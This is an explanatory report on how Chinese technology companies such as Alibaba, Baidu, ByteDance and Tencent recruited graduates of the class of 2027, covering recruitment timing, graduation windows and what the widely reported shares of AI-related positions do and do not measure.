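# AI roles in Chinese technology companies' graduate hiring for the class of 2027

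## How do Chinese technology companies hire new graduates?

China's large technology companies hire students on a yearly calendar. For students graduating in 2027, it began in March 2026, about fifteen months before most of them would finish university, and the companies opened recruitment in July and August. AI-related positions made up at least 80% of the openings at Alibaba and over 90% at Baidu, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026).

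Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and develops AI models. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. JD.com is an online retailer with its own delivery network. Ant Group is a financial technology company that grew out of the payment service Alipay, and Meituan delivers restaurant meals and groceries.

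Chinese technology companies' job advertisements often use a few terms. A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce code. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps, for instance searching a set of files, running a program and writing up the result. "Algorithm engineer" is the usual Chinese job title for someone who designs, trains or tunes AI models. AI infrastructure means the chips, computing clusters and software that companies use to train and run those models. 上海人工智能实验室 (Shanghai AI Laboratory), a research institute that also recruits on campus, advertised these last two kinds of work separately to 2026 graduates. Its algorithm posts covered language models, machine-learning theory and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). Its engineering posts covered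 software for training across many machines, compilers for AI programs, and the fit between software and chips.

### Who belongs to the class of 2027

Each company sets its own graduation window for a given year's class. ByteDance's class of 2027 consists of people who graduate between September 2026 and August 2027, according to 上观新闻's *字节跳动启动2027届校园招聘，持续加码AI人才* (2026). Alibaba's window runs from November 2026 to October 2027, according to 新浪财经's *一财主播说* (2026). Both include the summer of 2027, when most Chinese students graduate, so the difference doesn't affect the typical student. But only ByteDance's class includes people who graduate in September or October 2026, and only Alibaba's includes those who graduate in September or October 2027.

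Alibaba's notice covers graduates of both Chinese and foreign universities. Foreign universities award degrees throughout the year, which is probably why the graduation windows span a full year rather than one summer. The starting month seems to be more a matter of company habit. Baidu's window for the class it was hiring in spring 2024 ran from September to August, the same months as ByteDance's. For its class of 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory had a fourteen-month window for ordinary posts and a twenty-two-month window, starting in January 2025, for a programme aimed at exceptional students. It used the date on the degree certificate for both Chinese and foreign degrees.

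### The hiring year

Chinese technology companies start hiring from a graduating class by recruiting interns. Liu, in *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Vie for AI Interns*, listed plans announced by 11 March 2026. Tencent wanted more than 10,000 interns worldwide and ByteDance more than 7,000. Baidu offered over 5,000 summer posts to students graduating in 2027, its largest internship round to date. Meituan opened more than 3,000 internships meant to lead to full-time jobs for the same class. ByteDance's research, development and product interns could earn up to 500 yuan (about $73) a day. Alibaba opened its round a week later, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba kicks off 2027 intern recruitment with heavy focus on AI* (2026) reported on 18 March. On 1 April, ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the large general-purpose models behind the company's AI products, invited 2027 graduates to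 apply directly to the team for internships and graduate posts (ByteDance Seed, 2026).

Companies use the internships to choose permanent staff, a process called *zhuanzheng* ("turning regular") in Chinese and usually "internship conversion" in English. If a team leader wants to keep an intern, the leader asks the company for a permanent place. If the company grants it, the intern has a job to go to after graduation. If the team has no place, the leader may recommend the intern to another team.

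How often internships lead to jobs is hard to determine. ByteDance told applicants in March that it would convert more than half of that year's interns, while Baidu promised only that outstanding interns would have a chance of an offer. If ByteDance's rate held for all 7,000 interns, at least 3,500 would get a place this way. But ByteDance's rate was a forecast made while the company was competing for interns, and Liu doesn't say whether it counts interns who left early or turned down an offer.

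Students were warier in interviews published by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), whose *大厂校招狂卷AI，应届生懵了* (2026) features five job-seekers from the classes of 2026 and 2027. One of them, a literature student at Henan Normal University who goes by Frida, was an intern at a Shanghai company that sells abroad. Her team leader had promised to apply for a permanent place for her, but she kept sending out applications because she had read other students' accounts online of teams that took on five summer interns for one permanent place, or for none. Those accounts are hearsay, but they are compatible with ByteDance's figure, since a company can convert half its interns on average while some teams keep nobody. Conversion can also give rejected applicants another way into the industry. Another of the five had applied for AI jobs the year before, failed at the first screening every time, and then joined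 a large technology company by converting a summer internship unrelated to AI.

Students who don't have a conversion offer, or don't want to rely on one, apply in autumn recruitment (*qiuzhao*), the main season. It traditionally peaks in "golden September, silver October", but *大厂AI人才争夺战* (陈, 2026) describes how the start has moved earlier, into summer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, advertised a large round of hiring in June. Baidu opened on 9 July, ByteDance opened its main round on 3 August, and Alibaba opened on 5 August. *“AI+X”复合人才受青睐* (北京日报, 2026) reported that JD.com began at about the same time, and that Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi had published their openings by mid-August.

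ByteDance began recruiting even earlier for one job, AI product manager, which involves deciding what an AI product should do and for whom. It opened an "early bird" channel for the role on 13 July, interviewed candidates in person that month, and could make an offer within two days.

Guo Tao, an angel investor whom 陈 quotes, attributes the early start to an arms race in AI. He argues that a new graduate needs a year or two of training to become a core member of a team, so companies try to sign the best students before their rivals do. Competition for students would also push hiring earlier without AI. Once one company hires in July, a competitor that waits until September has to choose among the students who are left, so each company has a reason to hire earlier even if all of them would have preferred September.

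As a result, the stages overlap for students. Frida sent out forty or fifty applications before her final year of university, while she was still working as an intern.

A spring round (*chunzhao*) follows in the new year, for students who will graduate that summer and for places left open after the autumn round. Baidu's spring 2024 campaign took students graduating between September 2023 and August 2024. The next class also starts looking for internships in spring, so companies recruit from two classes at once. In March 2026, Meituan expected to hire 6,000 graduates from the class of 2026 while it was recruiting interns from the class of 2027. The class of 2027 will have its own spring round in early 2027.

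### From application to offer

The usual route is an online application, a test, several interviews and then an offer. Shanghai AI Laboratory's timetable for the class of 2026 is broadly typical. The lab took applications from 20 August 2025, held six sittings of a written test, interviewed candidates three or four times, and sent out offers as the interviews finished.

Most applications stop well before the last step. Frida kept a spreadsheet of 25 positions at the companies that mattered most to her. She had 15 rejections and one or two interviews. For the rest, either the status was still "screening" or she had heard nothing since an online assessment.

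ByteDance allows each student two applications during 2026 and two more from 1 January 2027, and closes each position once it is filled. A student who uses the first two in August has to wait until January to apply again, and the most popular positions may be filled by then. Saving an application for later carries the same risk. Applications through the early-bird channel did not count towards the limit, which gave would-be AI product managers an extra attempt. Other employers are less strict. Shanghai AI Laboratory set no limit, and Frida, who had not dared to apply to ByteDance, had applied for six positions at Alibaba and already been rejected for four.

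ByteDance says that in past years suitable candidates received an offer 18 days after applying, on average, and the fastest received one in three days. At the average pace, a student who applied on the day the main round opened would have had an offer by about 21 August, before the autumn term. The average excludes rejected applicants, so it doesn't show how long a typical applicant waits for an answer.

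### What it costs to miss the season

Many Chinese employers reserve places for *yingjiesheng* (fresh graduates), a legal and administrative status that expires. A student who misses a hiring round can lose that status, as well as the months they would lose in a place where employers fill junior jobs all year round.

Technology companies limit graduate hiring to people who graduate within a set range of dates. A student who left university in July 2026 without a job graduated too early for the class of 2027 at both ByteDance and Alibaba, and has to apply for jobs meant for people with work experience.

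The state reserves many more places for new graduates. The central government's civil service examination for 2027 offers 35,700 posts, of which 24,600, or 69%, are in offices at city level and below that recruit mainly fresh graduates, according to 新华网's *中央机关及其直属机构2027年度考试录用公务员报名即将开始* (2026). Registration ran from 14 to 24 October and the written papers were on 29 November, so a student could sit the examination and apply to companies in the same autumn. Most posts in the central ministries and their provincial offices go to people with at least two years of grassroots work, which includes jobs in companies. Someone who isn't recruited as a fresh graduate may therefore need to work for at least two years before qualifying for most of those posts.

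Smaller public employers also reserve jobs for fresh graduates. When 国家移民管理局, the National Immigration Administration, recruited for two of its institutes in 2026, all 16 posts were for fresh graduates. In Hunan province, 18 state-owned companies run a joint scheme to train future managers. For the 2026 intake, 湖南省国资委 (2025), the provincial body that oversees these companies, accepted only people who graduated between January 2025 and July 2026. Applicants also had to be under 26 with a bachelor's degree, under 29 with a master's or under 32 with a doctorate.

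A first job can also help a graduate settle in a big city. Household registration (*hukou*) ties a person's access to many public services, such as schooling, to one place, and big cities restrict who can get it. Under Shanghai's 2026 rules for new graduates from elsewhere, the *2026年非上海生源应届普通高校毕业生进沪就业申请上海市户籍办法*, the employer applies for the graduate's hukou. A company normally qualifies if it has at least one million yuan of registered capital, was registered in the city by the end of May 2025 and works in a field that fits the city's industrial plans. *关于做好2026年非上海生源应届普通高校毕业生进沪就业工作的通知* (2026), a notice from the city's education commission (上海市教育委员会), lists AI among the industries whose hiring needs take priority. A graduate whose first job is at a Shanghai AI company can therefore get a hukou that the same job might not bring two or three years later.

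A difference of a few weeks in graduation date can decide which year's jobs a student may apply for. Peking University added a November 2026 graduation date for postgraduates who were due to finish in January 2027. Both dates fall inside ByteDance's and Alibaba's windows for the class of 2027. However, 北京大学's *关于在校研究生申请2026年11月批次毕（结）业和学位授予的相关工作通知* (2026) explained to students that some government offices, public institutions and companies have hiring quotas that only the current year's graduates can fill, and that some provinces go by the year on the diploma. A student who chose January might be unable to take up a 2026 quota, and one who chose November would have to ask each employer whether they could still apply for 2027 places.

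The civil service applies the deadline less strictly. According to 新京报's *六个问题带你读懂国考招录政策* (2026), graduates of 2025 and 2026 could still enter the 2027 examination as fresh graduates if they had not found an employer and their registration and personal files were still with their university or a public employment agency. The National Immigration Administration allowed the same two years. A graduate who takes a stopgap job can therefore lose a status they would have kept by staying unemployed. The technology companies' graduation windows do not include this concession, so someone who graduated in July 2026 and was still unemployed in October could sit the civil service examination as a fresh graduate but could not apply to ByteDance as a member of the class of 2027.

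## What did the companies announce for the class of 2027?

Ten large technology companies opened graduate recruitment, or at least listed jobs open to graduates, between late June and 17 August 2026. Only Baidu and Alibaba gave the share of their openings that were AI-related. Most of the others gave growth rates or new job titles. Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Meituan had announced in March how many interns they wanted, but reports of their summer launches don't include the number of graduates they would hire. Reports on Alibaba, JD.com and Xiaomi don't include one either.

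| Company | Opening date (2026) | What the company announced about AI | Intake in launch reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late June | Highlighted jobs in model training and computing clusters | None |
| Baidu | 9 July | Over 90% of openings AI-related | None |
| Huawei | July (AI jobs listed) | Jobs in AI models, AI applications, and AI security and privacy | None |
| ByteDance | 3 August; AI product managers from 13 July | More than half of product vacancies in AI products; no overall share | None |
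| JD.com | 3 August | First use of AI interviews; no AI share | None |
| Alibaba | 5 August | 80% of openings AI-related | None |
| Ant Group | 10 August | Not established | Not established |
| Xiaomi | 10 August | Demand for AI-related positions up 50% | None |
| Tencent | 11 August | New AI jobs in technology, product and design; no AI share | None |
| Meituan | 17 August | Over 80% of job descriptions ask for AI skills | None |

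### June and July

DeepSeek advertised seven types of job in June, ranging from algorithms and data engineering to corporate functions, according to 陈. 北京日报 dated the notice to late June and listed some of the jobs DeepSeek had highlighted, including engineers for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a language model) and engineers to keep AI computing clusters fast and reliable. Neither account mentions graduation dates, so DeepSeek may have been hiring experienced people as well as students.

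Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent each opened a separate elite programme for a small number of top students before their main recruitment rounds. Baidu's programme, AIDU, opened in June, according to ITBear科技资讯's *百度AIDU计划2027届招聘启幕，为学子铺就教育新征程与职业新机遇* (2026). Alibaba's programme, Ali Star, opened in the week of 22 June. On 29 June, Alibaba brought 160 students from more than 40 universities to its Hangzhou headquarters to meet staff from over ten of its businesses, according to 财经网's *阿里星2027届应届生招募启动 160名顶尖高校学子齐聚杭州* (2026), a piece of company publicity. The programme covers foundation models, AI infrastructure, applications of large models, and chips. By Alibaba's count, just over 200 people have joined through it since 2011, or about 13 a year, so it adds very little to the total number of graduate jobs.

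Tencent followed on 15 July with its Qingyun programme, which covers six technical fields, including language models, AI agents and AI infrastructure. Interns on the programme may receive the same pay as permanent staff, according to 第一财经's *争抢AI人才，腾讯校招实习生有机会享受正式员工薪资待遇* (2026). Tencent's main round for other students opened almost four weeks later.

Baidu opened its main round on 9 July, well before the other large internet companies, and held a welcome ceremony for its class of 2026 recruits the same day. The round's 74 positions covered technology, product, sales, corporate functions and services for government and business customers, according to a China Youth Daily report cited by Global Times.

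ITBear科技资讯 published the share of AI roles in Baidu's graduate hiring on 14 July, in *百度搭子升级企业版上线；AI向善案例获联合国认可；2027届校招AI岗占比超九成*. News of the figure often carries an August date because Global Times published it alongside Alibaba's on 5 August.

ByteDance opened its early channel for AI product managers on 13 July, four days after Baidu's launch and three weeks before its own main round. The journalist 陈 connects the early start with the growth of Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. In 陈's interpretation, ByteDance had enough users to see a way of making money from AI and now needed people who could think of new uses for it. ByteDance did not give this reason itself.

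It is less clear when Huawei started recruiting. 北京日报 looked through its vacancies for new graduates and found AI jobs posted or updated in July. The newspaper didn't mention a formal launch or what share of the jobs were in AI.

### August

ByteDance and JD.com opened graduate recruitment on 3 August. ByteDance advertised eight categories of work, including research and development, operations, sales and game design, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Technology and product jobs made up more than 70% of its vacancies, according to 上观新闻. This figure covers all software developers and product managers, whether or not they work on AI, so it isn't an AI share, although it often appears near Baidu's 90% and Alibaba's 80% in news reports.

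ByteDance's figures on AI were narrower. It had 20% more product vacancies than the year before, and more than half of them were for AI products. It also wanted more algorithm engineers, but didn't say how many more. On its WeChat recruitment account, ByteDance wrote that every part of its business now had many AI-related jobs to fill.

JD.com listed at least eleven areas of work, including purchasing, logistics, healthcare, and insurance and finance. The AI news in its launch was that an AI system would interview some applicants, a first for the company's graduate recruitment, as 凤凰网科技's *京东2027年度校招启动，首次在校招流程中引入AI面试* (2026) reported. In a June interview summarised by Global Times, a JD.com recruiter said the company was still looking for researchers on language models and on multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. It was also hiring more people for AI infrastructure, for allocating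 computing power and for building AI agents. The recruiter's remarks don't show what share of JD.com's graduate hiring these jobs made up.

Alibaba opened its graduate recruitment on 5 August, and Xiaomi and Ant Group followed on 10 August. Xiaomi offered more than 17 categories of job in cities including Beijing, Wuhan and Munich, and its recruitment poster featured its own AI products, such as the MiMo language model. Its demand for AI-related positions had grown by 50%, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米2027届全球校园招聘启动* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *小米启动2027届校招 AI岗位需求增长50%* (2026). A week later, 北京日报 reported an increase of "more than 50%". None of the three reports gives the original number of positions, so AI could be a small part of Xiaomi's hiring or most of it.

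Tencent's main round began on 11 August, with jobs in technology, product, design, marketing and corporate functions. Zhao Guangli (赵广立) of China Science Daily reported in *“鹅厂”选材新动向* (2026) that Tencent had added AI jobs in technology, product and design, and was changing many existing jobs to make use of AI. Tencent was also recruiting in more than 20 countries and regions overseas.

Tencent accepts a much wider range of graduation dates than its competitors. Xiaomi has the same twelve-month window as ByteDance, and Meituan has the same window as Alibaba, but Tencent accepts anyone who graduates between January 2026 and December 2027. Someone who graduates in July 2026 can therefore apply as a new graduate to Tencent but not to the other four companies.

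Tencent also warned applicants about fraud. It told them to apply only through its recruitment site or with a referral code from an employee or official campus representative, and not to pay anyone for a referral or internship, according to DoNews's *腾讯 2027 校招启动，AI重塑岗位设置及人才标准* (2026).

Meituan was the last of the ten companies to open its graduate hiring, on 17 August. It advertised more than 100 kinds of job in ten categories, in cities as far away as Riyadh. More than ten of the jobs were new and specific to AI, according to 封面新闻's *大厂启动2027届校园招聘* (2026). Meituan asked for AI-related abilities in more than 80% of its job descriptions. This figure is similar to Alibaba's but measures something different, since a sales job that requires using AI tools could count towards Meituan's 80% without being an AI job.

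### Different accounts of Alibaba's launch

Reports differ on the size of Alibaba's launch. Global Times counted 13 business groups and companies and more than ten job categories, citing Alibaba's campus recruitment website. Chinese business media reported 16 groups and companies and eight categories. Those numbers appear in 陈's article, in 时代财经's *AI人才争夺升温！阿里2027届校招AI岗位占80%，瞄准AI复合型人才* (2026), and in 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴2027届应届生招聘启动 涵盖8大职类 AI相关岗位占比80%* (2026), which reproduces a report from the newspaper Time Weekly.

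The Chinese accounts outnumber the Global Times one, but they are probably not independent. They list Alibaba's businesses in nearly the same order and describe the job categories in nearly the same words, which suggests that the reporters worked from the same company material. Global Times may have counted what was on the website that day. Both counts could be correct if some businesses had not yet posted their jobs, or if the site divided the categories more finely.

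Alibaba was also reorganising its AI businesses that summer, which makes them harder to count. On 8 June it merged its Tongyi language-model division with a research lab to form Token Foundry, a division that develops AI models. In July it decided to combine three products into a single AI agent for companies. The team behind that agent, Qianwen Office, began recruiting graduates the same week it launched the product. 陈 takes this speed as a sign that Alibaba now commits people and money to new AI projects earlier, instead of letting several teams compete first, as it used to.

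The accounts also differ slightly on the AI share. Global Times put it at "more than 80 percent" in its opening paragraph and at 80% further down, where it cited GMW.cn, the website of the newspaper Guangming Daily. The Chinese business reports all give 80%, so that figure is better supported for graduate jobs. "More than 80 percent" may be loose wording, or it may come from Alibaba's internships for the class of 2027. In March, a 每日经济新闻 headline put the AI share of those internships at over 80%.

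That August, 封面新闻 ended its report on Meituan's launch with a lower figure for Alibaba's AI share, over 60%. The paragraphs giving this figure are about the class of 2026 and seem to date from August 2025.

Taobao and Tmall Group, which runs Alibaba's main Chinese shopping sites, went further than Alibaba as a whole and advertised only AI jobs, in technology, product and design. Technology roles made up over 90% of these AI jobs, according to *AI技术类岗位占比超9成！阿里淘天开启2027届应届生招聘* (徐, 2026).

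### How much earlier was the season?

Hiring for the class of 2027 started earlier than the traditional peak in September and October. Baidu opened applications almost eight weeks before the start of September, and all ten companies were accepting applications by 17 August.

The change from the previous year is much smaller. Global Times had already reported on technology companies opening their autumn recruitment for the class of 2026 on 4 August 2025. The old paragraphs in the 封面新闻 article list Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Meituan, JD.com and Xiaomi as having opened by 8 August. If those paragraphs do date from 2025, Xiaomi, Tencent and Meituan all opened later in 2026 than in 2025, Meituan by at least nine days.

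The main recruitment season had probably moved into summer by 2025, and not all the companies moved it earlier again in 2026. The clearest example of an earlier start in 2026 is ByteDance's early channel, which covered only one type of job. Baidu opened recruitment about a month before its main competitors, but that doesn't show whether it opened earlier than in 2025.

The season has also become longer, because it starts earlier but doesn't end any sooner. JD.com accepts applications until 30 November and Xiaomi until 31 December. JD.com's recruiters planned to start visiting universities in September, as in a traditional season. Taobao and Tmall Group expected to send its first offers in late October, at least eleven weeks after applications opened. ByteDance's average of 18 days from application to offer is therefore a poor guide to waits at other companies.

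### Who reported the figures

Much of the coverage comes from state media. Global Times belongs to the publishing group of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and People's Daily Online reprinted its article on 6 August. Global Times took its Alibaba figure from Guangming Daily, another Party newspaper, and its information on Baidu from China Youth Daily, which belongs to the Communist Youth League. Beijing Daily (北京日报) is the newspaper of the Party's Beijing committee, and China Science Daily belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution.

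State ownership of news outlets seems to affect the tone of their coverage more than the numbers they report. Global Times quoted an industry analyst, Liu Dingding, who contrasted the "scale and breadth" of the recruitment with the cost-cutting and slower hiring at some of these companies a few years earlier. The article gives no hiring figures for any company, so its readers can't check the claim about scale.

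The figures come from the companies. State and commercial media both report 80% for Alibaba and over 90% for Baidu, but none of the outlets describes counting the jobs itself. Their agreement shows only that they reported the companies' figures accurately, not that the figures are right.

Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, so the paper's coverage of Alibaba's recruitment isn't independent confirmation of the company's figures.

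## What do the 80% and 90% figures count?

Baidu's 90% and Alibaba's 80% are shares of positions, which can differ widely from shares of the people hired. Each company decides which positions are AI-related, and the reports on the two launches don't include either company's definition. A percentage can therefore rise from one year to the next without much change in the jobs graduates do.

### Positions and hires

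The Chinese word for "position", *gangwei* (岗位), can mean one person's job or a type of job that many people do. 张 (2026) used it both ways in one sentence of *互联网企业集中释放超20万岗位*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. ByteDance was offering about 7,000 *gangwei*, while Meituan was hiring 6,000 people for more than a hundred kinds of *gangwei*. ByteDance's 7,000 *gangwei* are individual jobs, while Meituan's are types of job, with up to 60 hires each on average.

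Some positions cover far more hires than others. In autumn 2024, Baidu planned to hire more than 3,000 graduates, including 235, or almost 8%, under a single title, machine learning and natural language processing engineer, according to TechNode (2024).

Baidu listed 74 positions for the class of 2027 but did not say how many graduates it would hire. If its "over 90%" is a share of those positions, at least 67 were AI-related, but the share of graduates hired into AI roles could be quite different. If 67 AI positions led to 20 hires each and the other seven, perhaps sales jobs, led to 100 each, about two-thirds of the graduates hired would be in AI roles. If the 67 led to 40 hires each and the other seven to only five each, the share would be almost 99%.

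If 3,000 hires were spread evenly over 74 titles, each title would have about 40. The machine-learning title in the 2024 example had almost six times that number, which suggests that Baidu's AI positions may be larger than average. But it was one of the titles with the most vacancies that year, so it doesn't show the size of a typical AI position.

Baidu may also have counted planned hires instead of listings, in which case the 90% would mean roughly what most readers assume. Alibaba's 80% is just as ambiguous. TechNode reported in August 2025 that over 60% of Alibaba's 7,000 openings for the class of 2026 were in AI, which looks like a share of people to be hired, but the reports on the 80% give no total number of openings.

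### What makes a position "AI-related"?

If the 90% is a share of listings, at most seven of Baidu's 74 positions were unrelated to AI, even though the 74 included sales and corporate jobs. Either Baidu advertised very few kinds of job outside technology and product, or it classed some sales and office jobs as AI. It quite possibly did class them that way, since someone who sells AI services to city governments works with AI in a sense, even if they do no programming.

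Taobao and Tmall Group classed all its positions as AI. 徐 lists the three main technical jobs as AI application developer, AI application algorithm engineer, and an engineer who improves AI agents through their data, training and evaluation. These are AI jobs by almost any definition, and technology jobs made up over 90% of the group's positions.

The rest are harder to classify. 陈 found that the group was also advertising for AI visual designers, AI experience designers and AI business analysts. An "AI business analyst" might study how shoppers use an AI assistant, build an agent that writes sales reports, or do an ordinary analyst's work with AI tools. It is also unclear whether the group had stopped hiring ordinary designers and analysts or had renamed their jobs.

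Other jobs at Alibaba emphasised AI without having it in the title. 陈 noticed that advertisements for overseas user operations (looking after a product's users abroad) and product experience design also asked applicants to use AI in practical work. Alibaba could reasonably have included these jobs in its 80% or left them out.

Employers outside the internet industry use the label just as broadly. The television maker TCL advertised for an AI short-drama screenwriter who understood the tastes of overseas viewers and could use AI tools to design characters and preview scenes, according to 经济参考报's *互联网企业释放超20万岗位 “AI+”人才需求攀升* (2026). Most of that work was already part of a screenwriter's job ten years ago.

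A narrow definition of an AI job would cover only people who train models or run the computers that models need. The share grows if the definition also includes people who build products with existing models, and grows further if it includes those who sell or design such products. The widest definition covers anyone whose job requires AI skills. The consultancy PwC (2026), in *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表*, tracks postings in mainland China that call for AI-related skills. Read literally, that rule would make every Meituan job whose description calls for AI abilities an AI job.

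### Yicai's count in April 2025

Sixteen months before companies launched hiring for the class of 2027, the same journalist reported much lower AI shares in English for the business news outlet Yicai. In *Alibaba, ByteDance, Other Chinese Internet Titans Vie for AI Talent*, Chen (2025) reported that AI roles made up about a quarter of openings at Baidu and ByteDance and an eighth at Tencent. Two months later, in *Tech firms ramp up AI talent recruitment*, Fan (2025) reported that 87% of Baidu's summer internships were in AI-related fields.

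| Pool (2025) | AI roles | All roles | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, job openings in April | 357 | 1,357 | 26% |
| Tencent, job openings in April | 332 | 2,567 | 13% |
| ByteDance, job openings in April | 2,353 | 10,000 | 24% |
| Alibaba International, campus programme | Not given | Not given | About 80% |
| Baidu, summer internships | Not given | Over 3,000 | 87% |

Baidu's two figures look hard to reconcile, but Baidu may have used a looser definition of AI than Yicai. The figures may also differ because the April ones seem to cover all of a company's vacancies, including those for experienced staff, while the internships were for students. A company needs experienced people to replace leavers in every department, from payroll to old products that still have users, but it can direct its student hiring towards whatever it plans to build next.

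The difference in pools could arithmetically explain the whole gap. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study of six Chinese AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, found that campus postings made up nearly 20% of open engineering roles. Suppose student jobs were also 20% of Baidu's openings in April 2025, and 87% of those student jobs were in AI. They would have contributed about 17 percentage points to the company-wide AI share. That share would reach 26% if only about 11% of the remaining jobs were in AI.

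That would mean Baidu wanted nearly nine in ten of its students for AI but only one in nine of its experienced recruits. That split seems unlikely at a company that develops its own AI models, so a looser definition probably explains part of the gap, though the figures don't prove it. Baidu's 1,357 openings may also be listings, some for several people, while the 3,000 internships are places for individual students.

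Alibaba International, Alibaba's overseas shopping business, shows how much the AI share depends on which jobs are counted. Its figure of about 80% is in the same article as Tencent's 13%, but it covers a campus programme and comes from the company's own recruitment website. Chen doesn't explain how the other three companies' jobs were sorted into AI and non-AI. If the numbers came from a filter on each company's website, Yicai's count would depend on company definitions too. ByteDance's total of exactly 10,000 is suspiciously round. It may be an estimate, or the most results the website would display. If the real total was higher, the AI share was below 24%.

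Published counting rules would settle some of these questions. Wu and colleagues explain theirs, which shows how much one decision can change a result. They found that Chinese AI developers asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience when postings with no stated requirement counted as zero, and 3.4 years when those postings were left out. Whether to count an "AI business analyst" is a similar decision, and Alibaba and Baidu haven't published theirs.

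### Percentages of part of the total

Some widely reported percentages cover only part of a company's hiring. For example, technical roles made up 85% of Ant Group's spring 2026 recruitment, and over 70% of those technical roles were directly related to AI, according to CnTechPost's *China tech giants spark fierce AI talent war with massive hiring drives* (2026). AI roles therefore made up at least about 60% of all openings (70% of 85%).

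The true share could be higher, because some of the non-technical 15% may also have involved AI. But a headline that gave only the 70% could have led readers to compare it wrongly with Alibaba's 80%, which covers all its openings. Higher percentages can mislead in the same way. If 80% of a company's openings were technical and 80% of those were in AI, the company could advertise an 80% AI share among technical jobs, even though the figures would only show that at least 64% of all its openings were in AI.

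ByteDance's "over 70%" is the share of its jobs that are technical or product roles, whether or not they involve AI, according to Yicai (2026) and 上观新闻. More than half of its product vacancies were for AI products, but converting this to a share of all vacancies requires knowing how many were in product. If product jobs were 10% of the total, AI product jobs would make up more than 5%. The AI share of its technical jobs, a much larger group, is unknown.

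In July 2026, 经济参考报 reported that ByteDance had recently opened more than 1,000 AI-related positions and, elsewhere in the same article, that it was offering about 7,000 jobs. The article doesn't say that the 1,000 were part of the 7,000, and the 1,000 may be listings that each cover several jobs. So dividing one figure by the other, which gives roughly 15%, may not show the AI share of ByteDance's jobs or that the company is much less interested in AI than its competitors.

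Xiaomi's figures are easy to confuse in the same way. Alongside the 50% growth in demand for AI-related positions, 北京日报 reported that product and research jobs made up 70% of the company's demand. The 50% is a growth rate and the 70% includes jobs without AI, so neither figure is the share of positions related to AI.

### Would 80% mean more AI jobs at Alibaba?

The AI share of Alibaba's graduate hiring rose from over 60% for the class of 2026 to 80% for the class of 2027. Whether this means more AI jobs depends on the total intake, which is unknown. If the percentages are shares of people hired and the definition of AI stayed the same, the number of AI hires rose only if the 2027 intake was more than 75% of the 2026 intake.

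If AI jobs made up 60% of Alibaba's intake of 7,000 for the class of 2026, there were 4,200 AI jobs and 2,800 others. With an 80% share, Alibaba would need a total intake of 5,250 to have 4,200 AI jobs again (4,200 divided by 0.8). To keep 2,800 other jobs at the remaining 20%, it would need a total intake of 14,000 (2,800 divided by 0.2).

| Intake for the class of 2027 | AI jobs (80%) | Other jobs (20%) | Compared with the class of 2026 |
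|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | Fewer of both |
| 5,250 | 4,200 | 1,050 | Same number of AI jobs, fewer others |
| 7,000 | 5,600 | 1,400 | A third more AI jobs, half as many others |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | More AI jobs, fewer others |
| 14,000 | 11,200 | 2,800 | More AI jobs, same number of others |
| 16,000 | 12,800 | 3,200 | More of both |

Alibaba could cut its intake by up to a quarter and still hire at least as many graduates for AI jobs as before, but it would have to double its intake to keep the same number of other jobs. On these assumptions, the number of AI jobs is likely to rise, and the number of other jobs is even more likely to fall.

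The 2025 share was "over 60%", so the thresholds are approximate. If the share was 65%, Alibaba would need an intake of about 5,690 to match the previous year's number of AI jobs and 12,250 to match its number of non-AI jobs, so the conclusion barely changes.

A change of definition would matter much more. Suppose Alibaba now counts designers and analysts whom it left out a year earlier, and 80% of its class of 2026 jobs were already in AI by the new definition. That class would have had 5,600 AI jobs and 1,400 others, and both thresholds would be 7,000. The rise from 60% to 80% would come entirely from the new definition, and both kinds of job would grow or shrink with the total intake.

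The AI share of a company's jobs can rise without the number of other jobs falling. Baidu offered over 3,000 summer internships in 2025, 87% of them in AI, and over 5,000 in 2026, more than 90% in AI. If the totals were exactly 3,000 and 5,000, AI internships rose from 2,610 to more than 4,500, and the others could have risen too, from 390 to almost 500.

### What the label can still tell applicants

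A loose label can still help a student learn what an employer wants. Wu and colleagues argue that companies have to reveal the skills they want in their job descriptions to find the right people. An employer that asks for skills it doesn't need has to sort through the wrong applicants. ByteDance, for example, advertised for someone to speed up its language models using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and the researchers inferred that it still ran models on Nvidia chips.

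This argument is stronger for a single job description than for a company-wide percentage. A recruitment launch is also publicity, so a company that wants to look advanced has a reason to put "AI" in as many job titles as it can. The label is more believable when the company has changed how it selects candidates.

Meituan added an assessment of AI competence to its 2026 campus recruitment for technology, product and operations jobs. Liu Pengnong, who runs that recruitment, told 经济参考报 that it covers applicants' understanding of AI and their ability to use AI tools. Several Alibaba businesses added a programming exercise with AI tools to their written tests, and ByteDance announced that candidates who think in an "AI Native" way would have an advantage. Applicants for design or operations jobs therefore have good reason to prepare for questions about AI, even if a stricter definition would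 not count those jobs as AI jobs.

Even then, an AI title doesn't always mean that applicants need AI skills. iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, employs "AI medical researchers" who advise on how to train its medical models and set rules for labelling the data. Most are doctors with years of clinical experience, and iFlytek trains them in AI after they join.

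## How did the AI share rise so far, and why?

The AI share of student hiring rose much more at Alibaba than at Baidu, where it was already close to 90% by mid-2025. Both increases followed a slump in which many Chinese internet companies hired fewer graduates overall.

### The hiring cuts of 2022 and 2023

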